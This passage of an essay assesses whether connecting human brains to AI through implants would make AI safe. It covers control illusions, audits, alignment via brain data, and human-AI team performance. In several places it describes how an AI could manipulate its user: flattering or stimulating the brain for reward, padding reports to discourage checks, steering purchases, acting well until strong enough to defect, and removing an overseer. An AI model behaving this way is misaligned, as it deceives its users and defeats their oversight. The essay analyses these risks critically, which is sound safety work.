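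Researchers could use the UCLA copilots to test directly whether people feel in control when they aren't, by running the copilots on recorded brain signals in some trials and asking participants to rate their control after every trial. For implants that stimulate the brain as well as read from it, experiments on people are infeasible for now, according to *Simulating "Neural Integration" of Human and AI through Mechanistic Interpretability*, which uses a language model as a stand-in for the brain. Stimulation that didn't suit the task harmed the model's performance more than suitable stimulation improved it, but this kind of simulation can't show what a person would feel.

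### Two implants that feel the same

Suppose a user can switch between two implants. The obedient implant decodes what the user wants and does it, but misreads 1% of commands. The predicting implant uses the brain signal only to detect that the user wants something, then does what this user usually wants in that situation, which is right 99% of the time. At 200 commands a day, either implant produces about two wrong results daily. With both implants, the right results arrive equally fast, just after the thought, and the user sees no other cause for them.

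On an ordinary day, the two implants feel the same to the user. They differ in what each would have done if the user had wanted something else, and the user can't learn that from how they feel about what did happen. A user might even prefer the predicting implant if its mistakes were less odd.

The user could still tell them apart by running the substitution test at home, deliberately wanting unusual things. If its errors are independent, the obedient implant would fail three such requests in a row about once in a million tries, while the predicting implant would fail all three nearly every time. But only a user who suspected something would run the test, and feeling in control gives no reason for suspicion.

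It also works only if the implant behaves the same way for every kind of request. A third device could carry out commands correctly except on one subject, such as which company's products to buy, that comes up once in 10,000 commands. A user who tried 100 randomly chosen requests would have about a 1% chance of hitting the exception. In everyday use, the exception would come up about once every 50 days, among some 100 ordinary decoding errors, and would look like another one.

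### Training, logs and audits

Advocates can reply that people supervise other complicated machines without relying on feelings, and could do the same here. Users could train with an interface that an instructor sometimes disconnects, and learn afterwards which trials were real. This might teach them to spot odd timing, and would certainly teach them not to trust the feeling too much. But Serino's participant still didn't answer consistently when sight and touch conflicted, even after two years of practice, and practice can't let anyone feel what a device would have done.

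Logs are more promising. A record of key presses and turns would have shown Wen's students at once that the program was discarding up to half of their commands, and a record of the decoder's output would have exposed the sham hand. But if the decoder misreads an intention, the log contains the misreading, so users would also need an independent record of what they wanted. An AI that does thousands of things a day would also produce more logs than its user could check.

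Outside auditors could run tests that users can't. They could replace live brain signals with recorded ones without warning, look for topics on which the device behaves differently, and repeat the tests after each software update. They would need access to the software, independence from the company that makes it, and permission to handle recordings of people's brain activity. Even then, they could miss a rare exception, just as users could.

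A merged system should have these safeguards. But they replace premise 4 with a different claim, that somebody would find out in time and be able to act. The protection then comes from the auditors rather than the closeness of the union. Auditors can examine an AI on a separate computer in the same ways, and more easily, because people's instructions to it are already in words that others can read.

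The user would also have to believe the auditors. A patient who says a device "became me" might find it hard to accept a stranger's report that it had been steering her, especially if she had never felt more in control.

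## Whether an AI connected to a brain shares the person's aims

Users and auditors have to leave most of a merged system's work to the AI, however closely they watch it. Premise 5 is that the AI serves the person's aims. Researchers call an AI aligned if it pursues what its users or overseers intend. Musk presents merging as a way to achieve alignment. Testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026, he described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human symbiosis", according to Fortune (2026). Washington Examiner's *Musk warns against 'Terminator outcome' in OpenAI testimony* quotes him as saying that symbiosis could achieve "an AI that is better for humanity".

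Advocates tend to run three claims together:

- A faster link lets the AI learn what people want.
- An AI that feels like part of oneself will act as part of oneself.
- A merged AI has no interests of its own.

Brain data may help an AI learn what people want, though researchers have only begun to test this. But an AI can know what people want without pursuing it, and neither a close connection to a person's brain nor the person's feeling of unity with the AI makes it pursue their aims. If an AI is safe to connect to a brain, its safety has to come mostly from how its developers built and trained it.

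### Learning what people want from their brains

Elon Musk argues that an AI cannot serve people who can barely express their will. In a 2024 interview (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Elon Musk*), he suggested that superintelligent AI might still need people as "a source of will". But he said that a person communicates at bits per second while an AI could manage terabits, so communicating with a person would be "like talking to a tree" for the AI. Someone who wanted to help a tree would struggle to find out what it wanted. Musk concluded that expressing their collective will much faster could help people align AI with it.

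The comparison exaggerates the difficulty, because AI models learn about people from an enormous amount of human writing, and we have no comparable source for trees. It also assumes the AI's goodwill, since Musk was describing "the most benign scenario", in which the AI's only failing is that it gets "bored waiting".

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues (2024) make a more careful case for using brain data. Developers commonly align a model by training it to give answers that people rate highly. A rating records what someone concluded but not how they got there, so a model can learn a shortcut that earns good ratings but fails in unfamiliar situations. Suppose two people each give an answer four stars, one because it is accurate and the other because it is flattering. Their ratings are identical, but recordings of their brains might differ. Mineault and colleagues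 expect such recordings to help most when people can't explain what they did, as when a driver instinctively avoids an accident, or when behaviour can hide states such as malice or sycophancy.

They also argue that because ratings and text are cheap to collect, brain data would be worth collecting only if it revealed something that behaviour can't or provided more information for the same money. In 2024 they had not yet seen a clear demonstration of its use for AI safety.

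One direct attempt failed. In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained language models on brain scans of people judging how wrong various actions were. Compared with training on moral questions alone, adding the scans did not consistently improve the models' answers or make their internal activity significantly more like the brain's. In the model whose activity was most like the brain's at the start, the correlation between predicted and actual brain activity rose only from 0.271 to 0.273. This is weak evidence against the whole approach, because the largest model had only 864 million parameters and, as Mineault and colleagues point out, there may have been too little data.

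Later studies have mostly tested whether brain signals show how people judge an AI's work. Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, used near-infrared light to track blood oxygen in the heads of 25 people. Software could estimate from these recordings how well an AI agent was doing at tasks such as landing a simulated spacecraft, and the estimates improved when the researchers added a little data from the individual user. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes an image generator that estimates its user's satisfaction from EEG and adapts to it. *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (2026) looks for signs of agreement while people talk to an AI, on the grounds that deliberate feedback carries little information. These are modest steps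 towards an AI that can tell when its user is unhappy with it.

In another experiment, reported in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026), models trained to match brain activity more closely became better at language. An AI could use that skill for any purpose.

### Knowing what people want and wanting to provide it

An AI can understand a person's aims without sharing them, just as a confidence trickster may understand a victim's hopes better than the victim's friends do. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make people happy, and which puts electrodes in the pleasure centres of their brains. The AI may fully understand that its programmers meant something else, but it would take their intention into account only as far as that helped it reach its goal.

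Advocates can reply that brain data could shape an AI's motives as well as inform it. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes "reinforcement learning from human brain", in which brain signals help to train a model as ratings do now. The proposal is theoretical, and its author works for a neurotechnology company, but the reply is fair because a model trained this way would come to pursue something connected to people's real reactions. However, the model might pursue the signal itself. An AI rewarded for a satisfied brain could learn to flatter, as one rewarded for high ratings can. If it could also stimulate the brain, it might use the electrodes already in place to produce the satisfaction directly, whereas the AI in Bostrom's example would first have to implant them.

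In *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should start out uncertain what those preferences are and learn about them from what people do. A brain interface could speed up this learning, but the designers would still have to build in the objective.

In Russell's approach, the machine's uncertainty about what the user wants gives it a reason to accept correction. Suppose a plan is worth 10 points if the user wants it and −10 if not, while doing nothing is worth 0. An AI that is 60% sure the user wants the plan can expect 2 points from going ahead (0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10). If it asks first, it can expect 6, because the user will stop a plan they don't want. Suppose brain data then makes the AI 99% sure. Going ahead is now worth 9.8 points and asking is worth 9.9. If the delay from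 asking takes away one point, the AI should ask when it is 60% sure and go ahead when it is 99% sure.

That is sensible if the AI really is right 99% of the time. But if a drifting decoder has made it overconfident, it will stop asking the user when asking matters most. So even an AI whose only goal is to serve its user could become harder to correct because it reads the user's brain.

### The comparison with the cortex

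Musk expects a merged AI to serve the person mainly because of how the brain already works. In the Fridman interview he said that the cortex is much smarter than the limbic system but "largely in service to the limbic system". An AI layer might serve both in the same way. It would also feel like part of the person. Wait But Why says that even if the AI disagreed with its owner about a strategy at work, "the debate will feel like thinking".

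The comparison shows that a more capable system can serve a less capable one, but not that connecting them causes this. In *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, an essay posted on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer niplav calls the comparison "leaky" because the limbic system isn't a more intelligent optimiser than the cortex with goals of its own. Musk actually compares the AI to the cortex, not the limbic system, but the objection still holds once this is corrected. The cortex and limbic system evolved together in bodies whose parts live and die together, and the cortex learns partly from reward signals that older parts of the brain send it. It was never an independent agent that became loyal after being connected to the limbic system. In contrast, a company trains an AI separately, for the company's own reasons, and can copy it and run it without the user.

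Musk's example also counts against him. He observed that people put a great deal of thought into having sex, mostly without wanting children. The sex drive evolved because it led to offspring, but the cortex enables people to satisfy the drive while avoiding offspring. An AI that treated its user's wishes the same way would keep the user satisfied while defeating the purpose behind those wishes. Musk said only that an AI might try to make the limbic system happy "in a benign scenario", which again assumes the good motives that merging was supposed to provide.

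Being part of a person also does not guarantee that something serves them. A tumour is made of a person's own cells and shares their blood supply, but it can still kill them. Feeling that a device is part of the body is no better evidence that it shares the person's aims. The robotic arm that moved with its user's breathing felt more like part of the body, but this gave it no new motive.

In *Artificial You* (2019), the philosopher Susan Schneider asks whether someone who replaced enough of their brain with AI components would still exist, and whether the components could support consciousness at all. If not, the merged system might keep pursuing the person's aims after the person had ceased to exist. Her argument applies mainly to replacing or radically altering the brain. An implant that only reads brain activity leaves the brain largely unchanged, so the risk to its user is smaller.

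### Whether a merged AI would have its own interests

An AI has interests, in the sense that matters here, if it has a goal that some outcomes serve better than others, whether or not it has feelings. Suppose a company trains an assistant to finish as many tasks as possible, but the user keeps interrupting it to check the quality of its work. The assistant would finish more tasks if the user checked less often, and it could discourage checking by making its reports long and dull. Connecting the assistant to the user's brain would not remove this conflict between their aims.

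niplav argues that an AI which pushes its goal as far as it can would have a reason to remove a human partner who is able to override it. Merging therefore helps only if the AI is already aligned, or isn't that kind of maximiser. This conclusion depends on an assumption that may not fit real AI systems, many of which might pursue their goals less single-mindedly. But the milder conflict with the user who checks for quality requires no such extreme.

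Advocates might answer that designers could make the AI's survival depend on the user's, for example by having it shut down when the user dies. An AI that needed to keep running would then have a reason to keep its user alive, much as a farmer has a reason to look after a dairy cow. But it could still ignore nearly everything else the user wants, and it would lose its reason to keep the user alive if a copy of it could run elsewhere.

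### The objection that merger presupposes alignment

These problems lead to the most serious objection to premise 5, which is that attaching an AI to a brain is either unnecessary for safety or dangerous. If the AI is already safe to attach, its safety came from elsewhere, and people could use it safely through a screen. Attaching an unsafe AI would give a dangerous system closer access to a person. In a comment quoted under niplav's essay, the researcher Carl Shulman called the idea of creating aligned AI through brain interfaces "quite dubious", because it "basically requires having aligned AGI to link with, and so is superfluous". In *Human Compatible*, Russell suggested that if people need brain surgery just to survive their own technology, they have probably made a mistake somewhere.

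The objection is too strong if it treats alignment as all or nothing. An AI might be well-meaning on most subjects but unreliable on a few, or behave well only under supervision, and better supervision would matter in either case. niplav grants that someone with a brain interface might follow an AI's reasoning as it happened and catch undesirable thoughts, but expects this to improve supervision only by a constant factor. If an interface made a supervisor twice as effective, an AI that then became twice as capable would cancel the gain. niplav still valued such research roughly 1.5 times as highly after writing the essay.

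Vitalik Buterin, co-creator of the Ethereum blockchain, is the most sympathetic to merging of the writers discussed here. He set out his position in the November 2023 essay "My techno-optimism", which favours fast progress in most technologies and more caution with AI (Fortune, 2023). Buterin expects somebody to build superintelligent AI eventually, and doubts that people using tools with their hands could compete with it. He therefore wants people and computers to cooperate much more closely, beginning with brain interfaces that cut the time for an exchange from seconds to milliseconds. ForkLog reports that he hopes for a future that is both superintelligent and humane, in which people are more than pets. In a later post he contrasted AI as an independent form of life, which he considers the wrong goal, with AI as a powered suit for the human mind.

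His safety argument avoids Shulman's objection because he doesn't claim that closeness changes the AI's aims. He reasons that if people give feedback at every step, they have less reason to hand over high-level planning, and the AI has less opportunity to do something they would reject. This would help with an AI whose aims are only roughly right. But the person would still need time to understand each step before approving it.

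Another reply is to join person and AI gradually. Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy considered this in a 2015 survey. They thought someone might keep roughly human values if they extended their brain with a prosthesis that had the same basic architecture and slowly integrated with the rest. Programs very unlike a brain could change how the original brain worked and might lead to what one earlier writer called "cyborg values". Today's language models are much closer to such programs, and nobody has yet built the kind of prosthesis Sotala and Yampolskiy described.

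Going slowly would let people stop if something went wrong. But in a discussion that niplav quotes from, Bostrom warned that a weak AI may behave well because it is weak, and turn on people only once it is strong enough to succeed. A long record of good behaviour would then encourage its users to let it become stronger when they shouldn't.

Advocates could also keep the AI parts too limited to have plans of their own. One commenter on niplav's essay suggests linking people's brains to one another and using AI only to translate between them. Similarly, niplav considers having people do the long-term planning while AI handles short-term steps. Bostrom discussed a broader strategy that he called augmentation, which starts with a mind whose motives are already acceptable and makes it more capable. He saw that the process might corrupt those motives. He also doubted that implants would soon be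 a practical way to enhance healthy people, since devices outside the body can provide most of the same benefits.

This is the best reply, because it explains where the good aims come from. The person supplies them, and the AI has no significant aims of its own to conflict with them. But the AI then inherits the person's flaws. Mineault and colleagues, who want AI to borrow from the brain selectively, cite war, prejudice and people's vulnerability to manipulation as reasons not to copy all of it. The arrangement also gives up much of the power that makes people want to merge with AI, which matters if other people run stronger systems that aren't connected to a person.

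### Links that write to the brain

Most of the dangers described so far would exist with any AI, but a link that stimulates the brain adds a way to influence users that bypasses their judgement. People have a lifetime's practice at doubting what others tell them, but niplav points out that the brain has had no such preparation for hostile signals arriving at its neurons. niplav adds that the brain's parts are too interconnected for restricting access to one region to reliably limit the influence. A biased writing assistant shifted people's opinions even though they could read and reject its text, and with stimulation there might be no text to examine.

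A device that only reads from the brain would avoid this, though the AI would still learn a great deal about its user's psychology. It could also influence the user through whatever it displayed, including the tools they used to inspect it. Not all of Neuralink's plans require writing to the brain. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* quotes the company's DJ Seo on speaking to an AI "at the speed of thought" and hearing its answer through earphones. That connection would be less close than Musk wants. Some patients would need an implant that writes. Neuralink's planned Blindsight implant would stimulate the visual cortex so that blind people could see, and Musk told Fridman that implants could also help with memory. But an implant that restores sight doesn't have to take its instructions from a general-purpose AI.

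The definition of alignment mentions users or overseers, and with an implant these may be different people. The maker chooses how the AI behaves, when to update it and what it records, so the AI could be perfectly aligned with the company and still steer the user towards the company's products. Brain recordings are also becoming more valuable, and *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026) warns that using them to train AI is likely to increase pressure to collect them outside clinics and research. A government that controlled the maker would have the same powers, and one essay niplav cites treats brain interfaces as a possible aid to lasting totalitarian rule.

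Users would find it hard to switch to another company. Second Sight, which made the Argus II retinal implant, ran into financial trouble and stopped supporting it, leaving blind people with hardware in their eyes that nobody would repair. NeuroVista, which made the seizure-warning implants in the study by Gilbert and colleagues, ran out of money, and at least one patient had to give up a device she wanted to keep. Someone who relied on an implant to think or remember would have even less bargaining power.

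An intruder who took control of an implant would gain many of the maker's powers without its legal duties. Wait But Why expects a large "brain security" industry to develop, but notes that a crashed computer can be replaced and "you can't get a new head". Designers could limit the harm by building safe stimulation limits into the hardware, keeping the parts that send signals into the brain separate from the AI, and providing an off switch that works without software. Each of these measures makes the AI less closely connected to the brain.

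## Whether merged humans could keep up with separate AI systems

A safe implant with an AI that served its user faithfully would protect people only if it arrived in time and the user and AI together could compete with AI running on its own. Premise 6 makes both claims. Evidence from chess and from experiments in which people worked with AI suggests that a person usually improves a machine's results while the person is the better judge, and often worsens them once the machine is better. Healthy people are unlikely to get surgical implants in large numbers before the mid-2030s, while one prominent group of forecasters expects AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. A slower forecast, with a median of 2040 for full automation, would leave more time.

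### The rise and fall of human-computer chess teams

IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. From 1998 to 2002, some of the world's top players met in León, Spain, for games in which they could consult computers. Eight larger online tournaments followed between 2005 and 2008, under "freestyle" rules that allowed any mix of people and programs. According to bbridgford's *The Rise and Fall*, three of the four finalists in the first tournament were teams led by grandmasters with powerful hardware, but two amateurs from New Hampshire won. Kasparov concluded that weak players who worked well with their machines could beat a strong computer, and even a strong player who worked badly with one.

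In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared freestyle teams with computers playing alone. In 2013 he used a newer program, Stockfish 4, to evaluate 850 performances by the teams and 849 by the computers from the same years. The teams' advantage depended on the measure. They produced 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice of move, when an even contest would have given them about 50. But when performances were ranked by the average size of their mistakes, the teams took slightly less than their share of the top places.

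The edge didn't last. bbridgford (2026), in *AI in Chess*, dates its end to about 2014, though this is approximate because the big freestyle tournaments had stopped in 2008. The same study puts the best engine about 820 rating points above the best human. Under the formula behind chess ratings, a player that far behind expects to score

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(820/400)) ≈ 0.009,

or less than one point in a hundred games. People and engines rarely play each other in rated games, so the figure is rough, but someone that much weaker than an engine can seldom tell when it has chosen badly. When Magnus Carlsen defended the human title in London in 2018, Wilkenfeld could describe the engines, which were playing their own tournaments online, as "the game's real elite".

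### When a person's check helps

A short calculation shows how a useful partner can become a burden. Suppose an AI answers correctly with probability p, and a person reviews every answer and can overrule it. The person corrects a share c of the AI's errors and wrongly overrules a share s of its correct answers. The review changes the proportion of correct answers by

c(1 − p) − sp.

A person reviewing an AI's answers might correct half the errors and overrule 1% of the correct answers. This review would raise accuracy from 73% to 86% with a weaker AI, but lower it from 99% to 98.5% with a better one, because the better AI leaves few errors to correct and many correct answers to spoil. In practice, the person would probably also catch a smaller share of the better AI's errors, since those that remain tend to be harder to spot.

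Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone.

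One team used the same set-up for several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, an AI was right 73% of the time, people were right 55% of the time, and the two together were right 69% of the time. At identifying birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

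The type of task mattered too. The combination did worse than the better partner alone by 0.27 standard deviations when people chose among fixed options, but better by 0.19 when they created something, such as a text or an image. That gain comes from only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between deciding and creating was statistically significant. Creative work often needs an idea from a person and then a lot of routine filling in, which the AI can do. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person gave the final answer.

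That is awkward for merging, because the proposal is meant to leave the final decision with the person. People did not do significantly better when the AI explained its answers or stated its confidence, so a lack of information from the machine doesn't seem to have been the main problem. This weakens a reply advocates could make, that these people used screens and a closer link would help them work with the AI. Dividing the task between the person and the AI in advance might work better, but only three experiments tried this, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant.

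The review is a limited guide to merging. Results varied greatly between experiments, the review left out tasks that people and AI can do only together, and the AI systems it covers are very old by the standards of late 2026.

Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a more encouraging study from 2025, based on more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that included both people and AI models were more accurate than groups of either alone. Doctors and AI made different kinds of errors, which tended to cancel out when the researchers combined their answers.

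This is good evidence that people can still add something, but it supports working alongside AI more than merging with it. Errors cancel only if they are fairly independent, and people who see an AI's answer often move towards it, as they did when judging sad and happy faces. If an AI's suggestions felt like a doctor's own thoughts, the doctor would probably come to share its mistakes.

The clearest remaining human advantage is in work that nobody can check quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff judged none of the results useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train a model on coding or mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but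 it may take years to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. On tasks like these, the averages from Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that a person and an AI together should still beat the AI alone.

### The pressure to hand over decisions

As AI gets faster, checking its work takes up a larger share of the total time. Suppose an AI works for 60 minutes and a person then spends five minutes checking the result. Skipping the check saves 8% of the total time. If a later AI does the same work in one minute, skipping the check makes the process six times as fast. A brain interface would save little of the five minutes, because the person spends most of that time reading and thinking.

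Once human checks take time without improving the results, an AI system's owner gains by letting it decide more. An employer might ask staff to approve only the largest purchases, then only the unusual ones. A trader with an implant might let the AI place orders all day and read a summary in the evening. Competitors who kept checking everything would fall behind, so even people who valued making their own decisions would have a reason to stop.

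A person could lose influence over a merged system even with the implant still in place. They might still feel involved, but their intentions would have less and less effect on what the system did as it became automated. A 2017 article in The Conversation raised this objection to Musk's proposal. According to the article, people might at first fill gaps in what machines could do, such as judging context, but there would be less reason to include them as the machines improved.

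Advocates can answer that people may keep a role in decisions even where separate AI systems perform better. Vaccaro and colleagues note that law, ethics or safety can rule out full automation, in which case the useful comparison is between a person working with AI and a person working alone. The human world chess championship has survived the arrival of stronger engines because its rules ban them and because spectators want to know which person plays best. Rules could also protect a human share in other decisions for as long as people care who makes them, as they do with elections and juries.

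Liability is less dependable. A hospital that has to pay for every wrong diagnosis will want a doctor to check the AI only while the checks prevent more errors than they cause. In the example of the AI that is right 99% of the time, liability would push the hospital to drop the doctor. A law could make the check compulsory, but a doctor who had to approve 500 diagnoses in an eight-hour day would have less than a minute for each, and would mostly be signing them without judging them. Companies in countries without such a law would also be faster.

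Shared values give people a more lasting role, because some questions have no correct answer apart from what people want. An AI may know better than a patient how a treatment will work, but the patient decides whether an extra year of life is worth the side effects. This is close to Musk's idea of people as "a source of will", but this role doesn't require an implant, since people can express such a choice in a sentence.

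There may also be time to write good rules. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, and hopes for a "co-superintelligence" of people and AI. Narayanan takes seriously the possibility that AI could break this pattern by improving itself, as several current forecasts predict.

### How fast separate AI is improving

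METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI completes half the time. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year. In January, METR (2026) had put the doubling time since 2023 at about 4.3 months.

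A tenfold increase in an AI system's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Fithian (*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that increasing the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

AI's time horizons are also shorter in everyday work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, technologist Ramez Naam (2026) compared estimates based on METR's data with figures from inside AI companies. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, he found that the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons in real work followed the same trend with a delay, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam thinks the gap is widening, which would make the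 delay longer.

Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will advance. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Their most important evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate.

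The alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is more sceptical and doubts that AI can keep accelerating its own research for long on a fixed supply of computing power. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) reports that Erdil sees about a 20% chance of AI surpassing every human expert before 2029 and gives a median date of 2040 for full automation.

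Merging could still help after these dates, because Lifland and colleagues define their superhuman researcher by comparing AI alone with the best human team that has no AI. People working with AI could be better than either. In chess, that advantage lasted about 17 years after Deep Blue's victory, if bbridgford's dates are right. It might disappear much sooner in research if AI improves as fast as these forecasters expect.

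### How soon healthy people could have implants

Neuralink received US clearance for human tests in May 2023 and took three and a half years from then to get permission for its pivotal trial. AiSeek's *Neuralink gains FDA approval for first pivotal brain‑computer implant trial* (2026) reports that the company plans to follow participants for 24 months after surgery. If METR's trend held for those 24 months, AI time horizons would grow about a hundredfold, from 27 hours to more than a year of full-time work.

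Even if the trial succeeds and regulators approve the implant for patients, elective use by healthy people would need further evidence. The table roughly estimates the timeline for these steps in the United States. It assumes few setbacks, and that trials in healthy people would take a little less time than Neuralink's trials in patients are likely to take.

| Step | Assumed time | Earliest completion |
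|---|---|---|
| Recruit patients for the pivotal trial and follow them | 2.5 years | 2029 |
| Review for people with severe paralysis | 1 year | 2030 |
| Early and pivotal trials in healthy volunteers | 5 years | 2035 |
| Review for elective use | 1 year | 2036 |

Several things could shorten this timeline. Companies could start trials in healthy volunteers before finishing trials in patients. American doctors are allowed to use an approved device for purposes the regulator has not reviewed, so a few healthy people might get implants from about 2030. Other countries may also move faster. In March 2026 China approved a Neuracle implant for clinical use, the world's first approval of its kind according to Chu (2026), in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology*.

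Easier surgery would also help. Synchron threads its device through a blood vessel, which avoids opening the skull. Tech Times' *Synchron Brain Implant Targets 2026 Pivotal Trial for First FDA-Approved BCI* (2026) reports that the company has raised $200 million to fund its pivotal trial. Headsets need no surgery and could reach shops much earlier, though they pick up weaker signals. A modest merger, in which people simply get a faster interface, might therefore arrive years before Musk's version.

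The biggest obstacle to approval of brain implants for healthy people may be the balance of risk and benefit. A person who cannot move or speak has a lot to gain from an implant, but a healthy person would be taking on the risks of brain surgery for a device slower than talking. Regulators would want to see a clear advantage, and no company has demonstrated one in healthy people.

Safety over decades is also unknown. Alexander (2026) reports in *Brain-computer interfaces are here but long road ahead* that companies are now focusing on collecting long-term data about safety and everyday use. Paradromics, whose implant achieved the high data rates in sheep, began its first human trials only this year. Its best evidence of durability, announced in October 2026, is more than four years of stable recordings from two sheep. Someone who received an implant at 30 might need it, or replacements, for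 half a century.

Merging billions of people with AI, as Musk hopes to do, would also require billions of operations. Neuralink has implanted a little over 30 people in almost three years. If that number grew tenfold every year, it would pass a million in about four and a half years and a billion in seven and a half. That growth would have to continue long after the early years, when large multiples are easiest, and there would have to be enough hospitals and surgical robots to support it.

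AI could speed up parts of this work, such as designing electrodes and training decoders, but a two-year follow-up would still take two years. If only very advanced AI could make implants available much sooner, people would first have to control that AI without implants.

### Making people smarter instead

Some researchers would rather improve human brains than connect them to machines. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (tsvibt) used to work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, he argues that making AI safe involves philosophical problems that nobody alive can solve in the time available. He wants to create many people seven standard deviations above average in thinking ability, a level about one person in a trillion reaches naturally.

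Benson-Tilsen dismisses BCIs as "weaksauce" for this purpose because programmers don't know how to write software that would make a brain better at creative thinking. He sees more promise in connecting brain areas to one another, or to another person's brain, because neurons can already use signals from other neurons. But he estimates that it would take more than a million extra connections within one brain to improve it greatly, and current implants provide fewer than ten thousand. Electrodes also kill more neurons than they record from.

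He thinks that editing the genes of adult brain cells could add at most two or three standard deviations, because many genes that shape the brain act before adulthood. He favours creating a baby from a cell with many gene variants linked to intelligence. Geneticists can already score a genome for such variants, and the scores explain about 12% of the variation in IQ between people. The correlation between score and IQ is the square root of that, or about one third. Choosing a genome ten standard deviations above average on the score would therefore raise expected IQ by a little over three standard deviations, or about 50 points, which is less than half of his goal.

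Scientists also can't yet give such a cell's DNA the right chemical marks, which control gene activity as an embryo develops. Benson-Tilsen considers this the main bottleneck. Even after scientists solve it, "the baby has to grow up". If the first such child were born in 2036, when elective implants might also become available, they would turn 25 in 2061. The method is also politically contentious, and the child cannot consent.

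Despite the delay, enhancement has one advantage over merging, which is that it adds no separate machine that might take over decisions or pursue its own aims. Its supporters also don't need enhanced people to work as fast as AI, because they want these people to work out how to make AI safe. But some of them might use their abilities to build powerful AI sooner. In *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), Benson-Tilsen still expects enhancement to reduce the overall risk from AI, and invites counterarguments.

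MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares similarly called for a worldwide halt to superintelligence development in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), and suggested making people smarter as one way to use the time.

### What a long pause would change

On the estimates above, a pause of about ten years would give companies time to offer implants to healthy people, while enhanced researchers would need a pause of about 35 years. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause. Benson-Tilsen writes that a delay "only helps if you have an out", meaning some way to make AI safe before development resumes.

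Merging would be a weak use of a pause. Surgeons could build a safety record and auditors could develop their tests, but people's own limits would be the same when the pause ended. If time horizons then began growing tenfold a year again, merged people would face the same pressure to let the machine decide. Rules would still have to protect their share of the decisions. Governments that could enforce a pause on everyone could probably enforce such rules too, and people wouldn't need implants to benefit from them.
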